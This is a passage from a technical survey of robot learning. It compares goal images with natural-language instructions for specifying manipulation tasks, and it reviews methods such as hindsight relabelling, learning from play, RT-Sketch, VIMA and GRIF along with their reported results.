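where $z'$ is the vector for the new camera frame. When the algorithm replayed an old action, it kept or changed the goal at random. In half of the cases it substituted a fresh draw from the autoencoder, and many of the others used a frame from later in the same attempt. This mixture worked better than either kind of goal alone. A made-up goal doesn't have to be one that the robot reached, because the distance gives every pair of frame and goal a reward. To use the trained policy, a person supplies a real photograph and the encoder turns it into $z_g$.

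A physical arm learned to reach in about 10,000 samples, or an hour of practice, and to push a puck in about 25,000. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended on average 4.5 cm from its target. With a version of hindsight relabelling that used pixel error as its reward, the average was 14.9 cm. Andrychowicz and colleagues had never used pixel error, so this result is stronger evidence against the pixel-error reward than against their method. In a simulated comparison that changed only the reward, learning was also faster with the learned features.

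Why the features work better is less clear. Nair and colleagues give a probabilistic argument for their distance measure, but the version that follows the argument most closely, which weights each feature by the encoder's certainty, did worse than unweighted distance. They suspect that a few features with very high certainty produced enormous rewards. An autoencoder also learns by reconstructing pixels, so a small object still contributes little to what it learns.

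The imagined goals caused a different problem. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing goals from the whole distribution assumes the robot can reach every scene in its data at any time. If its recordings include a white mug on some days and a green one on others, it may try to turn the white mug green. *What Can I Do Here?* (2021) describes the original method as one for learning in a single environment. The distance measured how similar two scenes were, regardless of whether any action led from one to the other.

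### Goals taken from human play

Goals taken from recorded behaviour are never impossible, since the end of a recording is always reachable from its beginning. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) built a method on this fact. People remotely controlled a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they liked, with no tasks to label and no resets between attempts. For the same amount of recording time, this play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 chosen tasks, and 14.4 times as much as random movement.

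Each training example is a random window of about a second from the recording. The last observation in the window is the goal, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions the person took to reach it. In the image-based version, an observation consists of a camera frame and the arm's joint readings. Seven hours of recording at 30 frames per second contain about 756,000 possible goals. Because the goal is an input and the recorded actions are the labels, the method needs no reward, and therefore no measure of distance to the goal.

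But people reach the same goal in different ways. If half of the recordings go around a laptop on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them heads straight for the laptop. Lynch and colleagues deal with this by adding a plan $z$, a short vector that stands for one way of getting there. During training, one network reads the whole window and encodes the way the person chose. Another sees only the first and last observations and learns to predict a distribution over such plans. The training loss is

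$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where the first term penalises wrong actions and the second penalises any mismatch between the distribution $q$ from the full window and the distribution $p$ from its two ends. At run time only the second network is available. It proposes a plan from the current frame and the goal, the policy follows it for about a second, and then the system draws a new one.

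One such policy, trained on up to seven hours of play, succeeded in 85.5% of trials on 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The demonstrations took an hour and a half to record, but a policy trained on half an hour of play reached 71.8%. All three figures come from models that received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. The play-trained policy also did better when the models used images, but the well-known percentages are stronger evidence about the value of play data than about goal images.

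The short windows are a limitation because a policy trained only on goals a second or two away has little basis for choosing its first move toward a goal that takes half a minute to reach. *PLATO* (2022), a later method for learning from play, criticises these uniform windows of one to two seconds and instead samples whole interactions with objects, which can be longer and vary in length. Imitation also reproduces the person's route, including any detours.

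### Estimating reachability

Reinforcement learning can produce a measure of distance that accounts for the route. A goal-conditioned value function, $Q(s, a, g)$, estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$. Suppose, as in the mug example, that the reward is −1 after every action that doesn't reach the goal and 0 once the robot gets there, without the usual discount on later rewards. The value of the best first action is then minus the number of steps that remain after it, which is −2 if the shortest route takes three actions and −29 if it takes thirty.

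Unlike a feature distance, this value puts two similar-looking positions on opposite sides of a wall far apart. The network learns it by consistency. The value now should equal the next reward plus the best value available from the next state,

$$Q(s,a,g) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Information about a goal thus spreads backwards from the moment someone reached it, and it can cross from one recording to another wherever the two pass through similar states. The result may be a shorter route than any in the data, or a route that no single recording contains.

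Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues applied this idea to goal images in *Actionable Models* (2021). Their method learns offline from existing robot camera recordings, without further practice or hand-written rewards. It splits the recordings into segments and labels each segment with its final image as the goal.

Relabelling creates a new difficulty because it makes every recording a success. With no failures in the training data, the network could fit it by giving every action a high value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try some of those overrated actions, and the results would correct their values. An offline method can't try actions, so *Actionable Models* lowers the values of those absent from the recordings. It also pairs recordings with goals from other recordings and uses the value function to estimate whether the new goal can be reached from the end of the recording.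 This lets the robot pursue goals further away than any single recording extends.

However, the accuracy of a learned value is limited by its training data. If nothing in the recordings connects two scenes, the network can only extrapolate the distance between them, and a wrong estimate can be as misleading as a pixel error. A feature distance does not need recorded routes, so it is easier to apply in a new room.

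### Which predecessors used goal images

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* justifies its use of photographs as goals by citing six of the "many previous works in goal-conditioned robot manipulation." All six give the system some kind of goal, but only about half use a goal image in the ordinary sense.

Finn and Levine specified goals with marked pixels. Lynch and colleagues used camera images together with the arm's joint readings, although their main results came from exact object positions. Chebotar and colleagues used goal images. *BC-Z* (2022) took either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task. *Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making* (2022) trained a model on sequences of states and actions, so its goals were states. *MaskViT* (2022), a video-prediction model, planned toward goal images on a real arm.

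Hindsight relabelling is still in use. Meta's team fine-tuned Octo, an existing robot model that accepts goal images, as a comparison for their planner. They trained it on recorded trajectories and drew each goal from up to 20 time steps ahead. The planner itself relies on feature distance, as DINO-WM did, rather than estimating reachability. Its encoder is much stronger than the one Nair and colleagues had in 2018.

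## What an instruction specifies, and how it compares with an image

A photograph of the mug on the plate shows one acceptable scene, while the instruction "put the mug on the plate" allows any scene in which the mug is on the plate, wherever the sponge lies and however bright the room is. The set of scenes that an instruction allows is rarely exactly $S^*$, the set the user would accept, because people leave things out of their instructions.

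### Conditions instead of examples

Some systems write the condition formally. ViLaIn, surveyed in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), translates an instruction and a view of the scene into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal for a planner. For the mug, the goal could be the single predicate On(mug, plate). Nobody has to mask the sponge, because the predicate doesn't include it.

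Language can also set conditions on how the robot gets to the goal. If the scene passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ during the task, a goal image constrains only the last state, $s_T$, while an instruction can constrain any of them.

| Instruction | Condition | When it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug to the left of the plate" | The mug is further left than the plate | At the end |
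| "Put all the mugs on the tray" | Every mug in the scene is on the tray | At the end |
| "Rinse the mug, then put it on the plate" | The rinsing comes before the placing | Across two moments |
| "Carry the mug upright" | The mug tilts by no more than a few degrees | Throughout the carrying |
| "Don't touch the sponge" | The robot has no contact with the sponge | Throughout the task |

A photograph can show a scene that meets either of the first two conditions, but it can't show the last three. A planner that scores only the final predicted state can't enforce those three either, even if it interprets the instruction perfectly, because enforcing them requires scoring every step.

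An instruction is also easy to revise. Hi Robot, another system in the same survey, turns a user's remarks during the task into updated commands for the robot's policy. With goal images, the user would need a new image for each revision.

### What the words leave open

Words are often vague about position. Suppose "near the plate" covers every spot between 15 and 25 cm from the plate's centre, and the user wants the mug within 1 cm of one particular spot. The ring has an area of $\pi(25^2 - 15^2) = 400\pi$ cm² and the wanted disc has an area of $\pi$ cm², so a robot that picks a spot in the ring at random will satisfy the user once in 400 attempts on average. The user could give measurements instead, but these are tedious to say and hard for a policy to follow. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, give the example of a fork 2 cm to the right of the plate and 5 cm from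 the edge of the table.

References can be ambiguous too. If there are two mugs, "the mug" doesn't identify which one is meant, and "the mug on the left" could mean the speaker's left or the robot's.

People leave more unsaid as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give to another person. They divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and measured three things:

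- Coverage is the share of these components that the instruction mentions in any form.
- Groundedness is the share that it gives directly, so that the listener doesn't have to work them out from the scene.
- Decomposition is the number of separate movements in the instruction divided by the number of events.

For a table with three mugs, the instruction "Put the mugs in the sink" has a coverage of 9/9. Its groundedness is 6/9, because the listener must look to see which objects are mugs, and its decomposition is 1/3.

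The average instruction grew from 9.1 words for tasks with one event to only 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. Over the same range, coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, groundedness from 0.89 to 0.27, and decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21. The participants were writing for a human reader, so they might have been more explicit with a robot.

Xu and Wu then measured how much such omissions lowered the success rates of three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. The strongest, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of trials when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell when one aspect of the wording changed.

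| Change to the instruction | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Describes things by how they appear in the scene ("the bin on the left") | 2.8 |
| Gives the desired outcome instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Groups several movements under one verb | 7.6 |
| Describes a whole set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| Omits the objects and destinations | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose ("I want the objects sorted by color") | 15.2 |

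The figures for grouped movements and whole sets come from the 54 and 50 tasks, respectively, that allow such wording, each compared with a fully explicit version of the same tasks. Referring to a whole category at once is one of the main advantages of language over pictures, but it is among the things these policies handle worst. Their performance drops much less when they have to work out what a description like "the bin on the left" refers to.

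Some of the failures have causes other than missing information. π0-FAST, the weakest of the three on multi-step tasks, succeeded in 8.2% of them when given the complete list of commands at once and in 19.5% when given the same commands one at a time.

The policies can also succeed without much of the instruction. π0.5 still completed 26.9% of the tasks when the instruction left out both objects and destinations, presumably because it could infer what to do from the scene and its training data. Some popular tests also make it possible to succeed this way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined the task files of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In one group, ten tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. But in the group of long tasks, eight of the nine scenes contain a single task, so a policy could largely ignore the instruction and still score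 well.

Finally, instructions need labelled data. Hindsight relabelling supplies goal images without human labelling, but somebody has to write the sentences. Only 56% of the training data for Octo, a robot model that accepts either form, had language labels (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024). The labels also often lack detail. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) observes that most policies use the instruction mainly to identify the task, and finds that the kind of description used in training matters as much as having one.

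### Four requests

A photograph specifies an exact placement better than words do, provided the camera can see the spot. If a table one metre wide fills an image 196 pixels wide, each pixel covers about half a centimetre, so the photograph fixes a mug's position to roughly that precision. To match this in words, the user would need to measure the position with a ruler and the angle of the handle with a protractor.

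**"Any clean cup."** With three clean cups on the counter, there are three acceptable results, and a photograph of the robot holding one of them excludes the other two. The user could supply a photograph $z_i$ of each result and have the planner use the distance to the nearest one,

$$\text{cost} = \min_i \|z - z_i\|^2.$$

This works until someone uses a cup or adds a new one to the counter, whereas the instruction stays valid. Averaging the three photographs would be worse, since the average may not resemble any real scene. To follow the instruction, though, the robot still has to find out which cups are clean. If the dirt is at the bottom of a cup and the camera is at table height, the instruction is clear but the robot can't tell which cups it refers to.

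The phrase "without touching the sponge" expresses a prohibition that a goal image cannot. An image with the sponge in its original place gives some protection, because the robot is penalized for a displaced sponge, but a robot that pushes the sponge aside and then puts it back still matches the image perfectly. A policy trained by imitation may not obey the phrase, however, because it learns from instructions that usually describe what the person did. Unless some of the recordings show people avoiding things they were told to avoid, the policy has little basis for connecting "without" with a different movement.

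**An object with no common name.** The user can show a picture of the object or point to it. In *DeicticVLA*, Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that accepts an instruction, clicks on a camera image, or both. In one test, the robot had to put soft toys, such as a crocodile and a mushroom, into a given basket. Its robot training data contained no toys of these kinds. It succeeded in all 12 trials when the user clicked on the toy and the basket, but in only 2 of 12 when it had just the instruction. A policy trained only on instructions succeeded in 4. These toys have ordinary names, but the policies couldn't reliably use them. An object with no name should be even harder to request in words. Unlike a goal image, clicks only indicate objects in the present scene, so the policy must have learned in training to put the first object in the second. Yanagida and colleagues add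 that clicks can't naturally express "any vegetable" or "all the red blocks".

### Comparisons from 2022 to 2024

A controlled comparison of goal images and language instructions would give the robot the same information in both forms, with the same training data and network. None of the experiments below does all of this, so their results also reflect other differences.

Cui and colleagues tested whether pretrained networks could recognise a finished task without any robot training. The network searched recordings of a simulated robot in a kitchen for the 25 frames that best matched a goal, and its score was the share of those frames in which the task was done. The main comparison used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million internet images and their captions to place matching images and text close together.

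| Form of the goal | One task in the recordings | All tasks in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Photograph from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawing | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | 0% |

Random picks would have scored 11.4% in the easier test, so the text didn't help there. CLIP encoded all four kinds of goal, which removes one possible confound. But the photographs of the same kitchen shared its furniture and rendering style with the frames, so the ranking partly reflects how closely each kind of goal resembles the robot's images. The text result is better evidence about CLIP than about language, since no robot acted on the text in this experiment and later policies follow many instructions that CLIP could not have matched to the right frames.

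Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, trained policies with a method called DeL-TaCo, which gives a simulated arm both an instruction and a demonstration. The network receives the demonstration as two or four frames of a recording. Each of the 300 tasks is to put one of three objects into one of two containers, and the tasks are deliberately ambiguous. A demonstration might show a cup going into a red container at the front left. If the containers have since moved, the robot can't tell whether the cup belongs in the red container, the front one or the left one. The instruction resolves this, but it may refer to the object by a word that wasn't in the policy's training data, and the demonstration helps show what that word means.

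| What the policy received | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only | First test, with CLIP as encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 17.1% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% | 15.8% |

Combining the instruction and the demonstration worked best each time, though with CLIP the gain over the instruction alone was smaller than the variation between runs. Whether the instruction or the demonstration did better alone depended on the test and the encoder. In the first two columns, a pretrained language model encoded the instruction and a small network trained from scratch encoded the demonstration. When Yu and Mooney replaced both with CLIP, which had been trained on few images like those in their simulation, demonstrations became nearly useless. The experiment gives good evidence that the two forms complement each other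 on tasks designed to need both, but little evidence about which is better.

It also showed that a policy given only demonstrations needed further training on about 50 extra demonstrations of each new task to match the policy given one demonstration and one sentence.

Sundaresan and colleagues compared three policies on a real robot. One took language instructions, one took goal images, and one, RT-Sketch, took drawings of the desired scene. All three learned from the same set of about 80,000 recordings. Drawing a sketch for every recording was impractical, so the researchers drew 500, used them to train a network to turn photographs into sketches, and applied it to the last frame of each recording. They tested six skills in 15 scenarios each. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the objects' final positions and their positions in a reference photograph, and the share of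 runs in which the robot retried excessively.

| Test | Error: language | Error: sketch | Error: image | Retrying: language | Retrying: sketch | Retrying: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Pick from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
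| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Place upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |
| Extra objects in the scene | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Ambiguous wording | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

The image policy kept adjusting objects to match the picture exactly, and sometimes knocked them off the table. This retrying fits the idea that goal images over-specify the task. With five to nine extra objects in the scene, the policy often picked up and put down the wrong one.

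The error figures are harder to interpret because they measure distance from a photograph that the language policy never received. "Move the apple near the orange" allows many final positions, so a robot can follow it perfectly and still score badly. The measure also ignores orientation. When the task was to stand a can or bottle upright, the language policy had the largest error, yet it was the only one that reliably stood the object up. The other two tended to move it to the right place and stop, even though the goal-image policy had been given a picture of an upright can.

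The sketch policy had two further advantages. Its training goals were a random mixture of sketches, coloured sketches, edge maps and photographs, while the image policy's were all photographs, so the greater variety may explain some of the sketch policy's robustness. The sketches in the main tests were also traced over a photograph of the finished scene, which a real user wouldn't have. Freehand drawings raised the error on the "move near" task from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels, more than the language policy's 5.43, although the freehand result comes from only five trials.

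In the last two rows of the table, the test with extra objects had no language policy, and the test with ambiguous wording had no image policy. The ambiguous wording test had 15 scenarios, including requests such as "move apple near orange" with several oranges on the table, and "complete the rainbow". Some of the wording was unlike anything in the language policy's training, so the result reflects unfamiliar wording as well as ambiguity.

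Ghosh and colleagues compared goal images and language instructions within one policy, Octo. On the tasks for one type of robot arm, Octo had a 25% higher success rate with goal images. Their paper offers two explanations. One is that goal images carry more information about how to do the task, and the other is that the 44% of recordings without language labels could train the policy only on goal images. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because using a single policy removes differences in the network's main body but not in the amount of training with each kind of goal.

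### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments compare instructions with clicks, demonstrations or generated pictures more often than with photographs of the goal. Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, described earlier, is an exception. In it, goal images helped with recoloured blocks but not with inserting tubes.

Experiments by Yanagida and colleagues show how training a single policy on several ways of specifying a task can distort a comparison between them. They trained one policy on both instructions and clicks, and another on instructions alone, using the same demonstrations and the same number of steps. In a task of picking one block out of six, using familiar wording, the instruction-only policy succeeded in 17 of 24 trials. The combined policy succeeded in 7 with instructions and 11 with clicks. A comparison based only on the combined policy would therefore favour clicks,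 even though the instruction-only policy had the best result.

Clicks had a clear advantage when familiar descriptions were swapped between training and testing, for example by counting blocks from the right instead of the left. The instruction-only policy fell to 2 successes in 16 trials, while the policy that used clicks had 10. In a similar task with bowls, the instruction-only policy succeeded in 1 of 15 trials and the click policy in 13. A person can easily count from the other side, so these failures reflect weak grounding rather than ambiguity in the request.

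Detailed text can give a policy nearly everything it needs from a demonstration. *StellaVLA* (2026) shows a policy an example of the task through images and a structured description of the subgoals and movements. Removing the images at test time left the success rate on LIBERO at 98.8% and lowered it only from 85.1% to 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant. Among separately trained versions, the one given only images did slightly better on the standard tasks than the one given only text. Scores on those tasks are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference to show. The description is far more detailed than anything a user would type, which suggests that the amount of detail in a specification can matter more than whether it consists of words or pixels.

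A goal image can help even when the user provides no extra information. *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) generates a goal image from the instruction and the first camera frame, then feeds it to an existing VLA alongside the instruction. In a simulated test with varied lighting, backgrounds and objects, this raised one model's success rate from 61.3% to 74.7%. Since the user specified nothing more, the gain must have come from the image model's knowledge, the extra training, or the policy's ability to use the same request more easily as a picture.

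### Prompts that mix words and pictures

Each form specifies some things the other leaves out, so a user may want to combine them in one request. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) defines a prompt as any sequence of text and images, such as "put [picture of an object] into [picture of a container]". A plain goal image becomes "rearrange objects to match [picture of the scene]", where the words specify what the picture is for.

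Combining pictures with words helps with objects that have no common name. A VIMA prompt can define made-up words such as "dax" and "blicket" with pictures, then use them in an instruction. A prompt can also forbid something that is easier to show than to describe, as in "do not enter [picture of a room]". For the mug, a user could send a photograph of the exact placement with the words "match the mug only, and don't touch the sponge".

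To process such a prompt, VIMA runs an object detector on each picture and turns every object into a vector that represents its appearance and position. It inserts these vectors among the word vectors, and a pretrained language model encodes the whole sequence. A second network, the controller, uses the encoded prompt each time it selects an action. The actions are predefined movements such as "pick and place" and "wipe", so the system doesn't have to learn fine motor control.

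Jiang and colleagues built 17 kinds of simulated tabletop task, trained on 650,000 recordings of 13 of them and kept four for testing. In the hardest tests, their model, VIMA, succeeded up to 2.9 times as often as the alternative designs. This result supports representing pictures as objects and giving the controller access to the prompt at every step. It doesn't show that combining words and pictures in a prompt works better than using either alone, because all the designs received the same mixed prompts.

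*Interleave-VLA* (2025) applied the idea to real robots. It automatically converted the text instructions in 210,000 recorded episodes into instructions that mix text and images, then used these episodes to adapt existing VLAs. The paper reports two to three times better generalisation. The robots could also follow prompts with sketches, cropped photographs and internet pictures, none of which had appeared in training. Pictures make the prompts much longer, so training needs more computation and often more steps.

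A user can make an instruction less ambiguous by marking a point on an image, which takes less effort than providing a goal image. Some versions of *MolmoB0T* (2026), a family of policies trained in simulation, accept the first camera frame and the coordinates of one or more points along with the instruction. If there are two identical mugs on the table, the user can type "put this mug on the plate" and mark the one they mean.

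## Training one policy on images and instructions together

Robot recordings supply far more goal images than instructions, because hindsight relabelling produces goal images automatically, while a person has to write each instruction. Several research groups have therefore trained a single policy on both. The policy can learn most of its movements from the goal images and needs the instructions only to learn what the words refer to.

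The usual design has two encoders and one policy. One encoder turns a goal image into a vector $z$, and the other turns an instruction into a vector of the same length. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, uses the current observation $s$ and the vector from either encoder to pick an action $a$. For this to work, "put the mug on the plate" and a photograph of the mug on the plate must be encoded as vectors that lead the policy to the same behaviour.

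### Multi-context imitation learning

Lynch and Sermanet (2020) introduced this design, which they called multi-context imitation learning, in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*. They started from play recordings of the kind Lynch and colleagues had used, and took the last frame of each short window as its goal image. For a small random sample of windows, untrained annotators watched the video and wrote the instruction they would give to get the robot from the first frame to the last. Less than 1% of the data needed such a label.

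Each training step draws one batch of windows with goal images and another with instructions. It then adjusts both encoders and the policy to make the recorded actions more probable. For one example from each batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s, z_{\text{image}}) + \log \pi(a' \mid s', z_{\text{text}})\right].$$

No term in the loss compares $z_{\text{image}}$ with $z_{\text{text}}$. The two encoders could produce entirely different vectors for the same task without raising the loss, as long as the policy chose the right actions for both. Any agreement between the vectors comes only from the shared policy.

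| Training data | Goal at test time | 18 single tasks | Four tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play with goal images | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Play with goal images and a few instructions | Instruction | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, with a pretrained language encoder | Instruction | 74.1% | 61.8% |
| Labelled demonstrations, no play | Instruction | 20.0% | 7.1% |

The policy thus followed instructions about as well as an earlier one followed goal images. The policy in the last row was trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. When Lynch and Sermanet cut the play data to the same size, their method still reached 47.1% on single tasks, so its advantage came from the kind of data as well as the amount.

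These experiments all took place in one simulated room with a fixed set of objects, where a robot can sometimes succeed without understanding the request. Given instructions in 16 languages that shared no vocabulary with the training data, the policy without a pretrained language encoder still succeeded in 27.9% of trials, while random actions never succeeded. The pretrained multilingual encoder raised the success rate to 56.0%.

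### An explicit link between videos and sentences

Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022), in *BC-Z*, worked with physical robots and added a term that does compare the vectors. Their policy, which accepts a sentence or a video instead of a goal image, learned from 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks. A pretrained network, which stays fixed, encodes each sentence as 512 numbers. The video encoder learns by minimising

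$$-\log \pi(a \mid s, z_{\text{video}}) + D_{\cos}(z_{\text{video}}, z_{\text{text}}).$$

The first term favors vectors that let the policy reproduce the robot's actions on that task. The second is the cosine distance between the video's vector and the sentence's, which shrinks as their directions get closer. Without this second term, the encoder tended to overfit to the objects in the opening scene and performed poorly on new tasks.

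Even with this term, the policy did much worse with videos than with sentences. On training tasks, it succeeded in 40% of trials with sentences and 24% with new videos. On 28 tasks that were absent from training, the figures were 32% and 4%. The 44% in the paper's abstract leaves out tasks on which the robot never succeeded. One likely reason for the gap is that training pulled videos toward sentences only for the 100 known tasks, so a video of a new task may not end up near its own sentence.

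The method also saved little labeling, because every demonstration belonged to one of 100 planned tasks and one command per task was enough to label them all.

### GRIF

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) combined an explicit link between the vectors with a large amount of unlabelled data. Its system, GRIF, has a language encoder $f(\ell)$, an image encoder $h(s_0, g)$ that takes both the starting image $s_0$ and the goal image $g$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. The data were 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without, mostly of toy food, utensils and containers in kitchen scenes.

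Training has two stages. The first trains the encoders on the labelled recordings to give similar vectors to an instruction and the image pair from the same recording. The second freezes the encoders and trains the policy by behavioural cloning, with $z = f(\ell)$ on the labelled recordings and $z = h(s_0, g)$ on all recordings. At run time the user types an instruction, and the policy uses $z = f(\ell)$.

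GRIF's encoder takes the starting image $s_0$ as well as the goal image $g$ because instructions often describe a change. Suppose the goal image shows a metal pan in the middle of the table. The paper's example instruction, "move the metal pan to the left", fits if the pan started on the right, but the opposite instruction fits if it started on the left. The encoder needs $s_0$ to tell these cases apart. He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, a blog post about GRIF, add that the vectors become easier to learn because they can leave out most of what the images contain and mainly represent what changed. Cui and colleagues had used the same idea when they subtracted the features of a "before" picture, whereas GRIF's encoder learns how to compare the two images.

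#### The contrastive loss

GRIF measures how well an instruction matches an image pair by the cosine similarity of their vectors, $C(s_0, g, \ell) = \cos(f(\ell), h(s_0, g))$. The loss treats matching as a multiple-choice question, in which the encoders must pick out the image pair that belongs to an instruction from among $k$ pairs from other recordings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}\to\text{goal}} = -\log \frac{e^{C(s_0, g, \ell)/\tau}}{e^{C(s_0, g, \ell)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{C(s_0^i, g^i, \ell)/\tau}}.$$

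The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the instruction is "move the pan to the left". The matching image pair has a similarity of 0.8, a pair in which the pan moves right has 0.6, and a pair in which a drawer closes has 0.1. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the first two similarities were swapped, the fraction would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. A second term scores the match in the other direction, comparing one image pair with several instructions, and the full loss is the sum of the two terms.

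The wrong answers used in training have to be hard to rule out. When Myers and He drew them at random from the whole dataset, the encoders often learned to match an instruction to a scene and ignored the task. The researchers therefore took up to half of the wrong answers from other recordings of the same scene, where the objects alone aren't enough to identify the right answer.

Both encoders start from CLIP. Because CLIP's image encoder takes one image, Myers and colleagues stacked the starting image $s_0$ and the goal image $g$ and gave the first layer two copies of its original weights $W$, each halved. That layer computes $\tfrac{1}{2}(W s_0 + W g)$, which is the same whichever image comes first. Before further training, the network therefore can't distinguish a move to the left from a move to the right, and must learn to do so from the labelled robot recordings.

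#### Results and ablations

The main test used a physical arm, three scenes and 15 instructions, with 10 trials per instruction in scenes A and B and five in scene C. The paper calls the instructions unseen, while the blog post describes them as a mix of well-represented and new ones. Two of the comparison policies were based on other methods, one by Lynch and Sermanet and one by Jang and colleagues, adapted to the same data. The table gives averages over the instructions in each scene.

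| Policy | Scene A | Scene B | Scene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIF | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| Joint training with a cosine term | 34% | 33% | 75% |
| Joint training with no alignment term | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Instructions only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fifth policy, which used fixed image features from another pretrained network, also failed every time. To find out which parts of GRIF mattered, Myers and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time and repeated the eight tasks in scene A.

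| Version of GRIF | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74% |
| Alignment and policy trained at the same time | 71% |
| Labelled recordings only | 48% |
| Goal image without the starting image | 41% |
| No contrastive loss | 41% |
| No CLIP | 8% |

CLIP made the largest difference. Without it, GRIF did worse in scene A than both joint-training policies, which didn't use CLIP either. So much of GRIF's lead over them comes from what CLIP had already learned, although the contrastive loss added another 33 percentage points.

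The starting image helped too, but less than Myers and colleagues suggest. They write that the version without it "fails almost completely", but it averaged 41% success across their tasks. Without the starting image, success fell by about as much on the two instructions to move something to the front or the left (35 points on average) as on the other six (32 points), although the pan example would lead one to expect a larger difference. The starting image may help more by letting the policy leave out the unchanged parts of the scene than by helping it work out the direction of movement, but with only ten trials per task, the evidence for this is weak.

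The lack of unlabelled recordings, which Myers and colleagues blame for the instruction-only policy's failure, explains only part of the gap between that policy and GRIF. GRIF reached 48% with the same 7,000 labelled recordings alone, so CLIP and training on goal images must account for a large part of the gap. Adding the unlabelled recordings raised the result by 26 points, mainly by improving how the robot handled objects.

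A separate test measured the encoders without the robot. They ranked 256 image pairs by similarity to an instruction from a recording outside the training set. The correct pair was in the top five 86% of the time after training on 7,000 labels, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000. Picking five pairs at random would include the correct one about 2% of the time.

### Can a sentence and an image pair mean the same thing?

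GRIF assumes, as He and Myers state, that some instructions and goal images specify the same behaviour, so the image vector can stand in for the missing instruction when a recording is unlabelled. This holds only loosely, because one sentence can match many image pairs and vice versa.

The same recording can fit several instructions. If a mug moves onto a plate, the recording may fit "put the mug on the plate", "move the mug to the left" and "clear some space next to the sponge". *How to Instruct Your Robot* uses this variety by pairing training frames with one of four captions, each about a different aspect of the same moment. GRIF's training data also had some variety, because a language model wrote five paraphrases of every instruction. Some paraphrases of "put the mushroom in the metal pot" mentioned an iron cauldron or a tin pot instead, which slightly changed the request. An instruction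 can also fit many recordings, as "put the mug on the plate" fits every recording in which a mug ends up anywhere on a plate.

Such extra matches are common in ordinary photographs. *ECCV Caption* (2022) used people and machines to search for correct matches missing from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. It found 3.6 times as many correct captions for images as the original labels contained, and 8.5 times as many correct images for captions.

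Contrastive training usually ignores this. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which matches X-rays to medical reports, notes that the standard method treats each labelled pair as the only correct match, so other correct matches count as errors and can mislead the training. Suppose that in a batch of 256 recordings, five of the other instructions also fit a given image pair. Perfectly accurate encoders would give all six instructions equal similarity, so the fraction in the loss could not exceed 1/6 and the loss could not fall below 1.8. Training could lower it further only by scoring the labelled instruction above the other five, which are equally true. GRIF's practice of taking wrong answers from the same scene probably makes this problem more common, because several recordings of one scene may show the same task.

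A second drawback affects users who supply a goal image. Two recordings with the same instruction may end with the mug in different places on the plate. The loss pulls both image pairs toward that instruction's vector and does nothing to preserve the difference between them. Once the encoder discards the mug's exact position, the policy can't recover it from $z$. Myers and colleagues consider this an advantage because the policy can't come to depend on details that an instruction would never provide. But exact placement is one of the main reasons to use a picture. Their tests couldn't reveal this drawback because the user always gave an instruction and a placement counted as correct if any part of the object was on the target.

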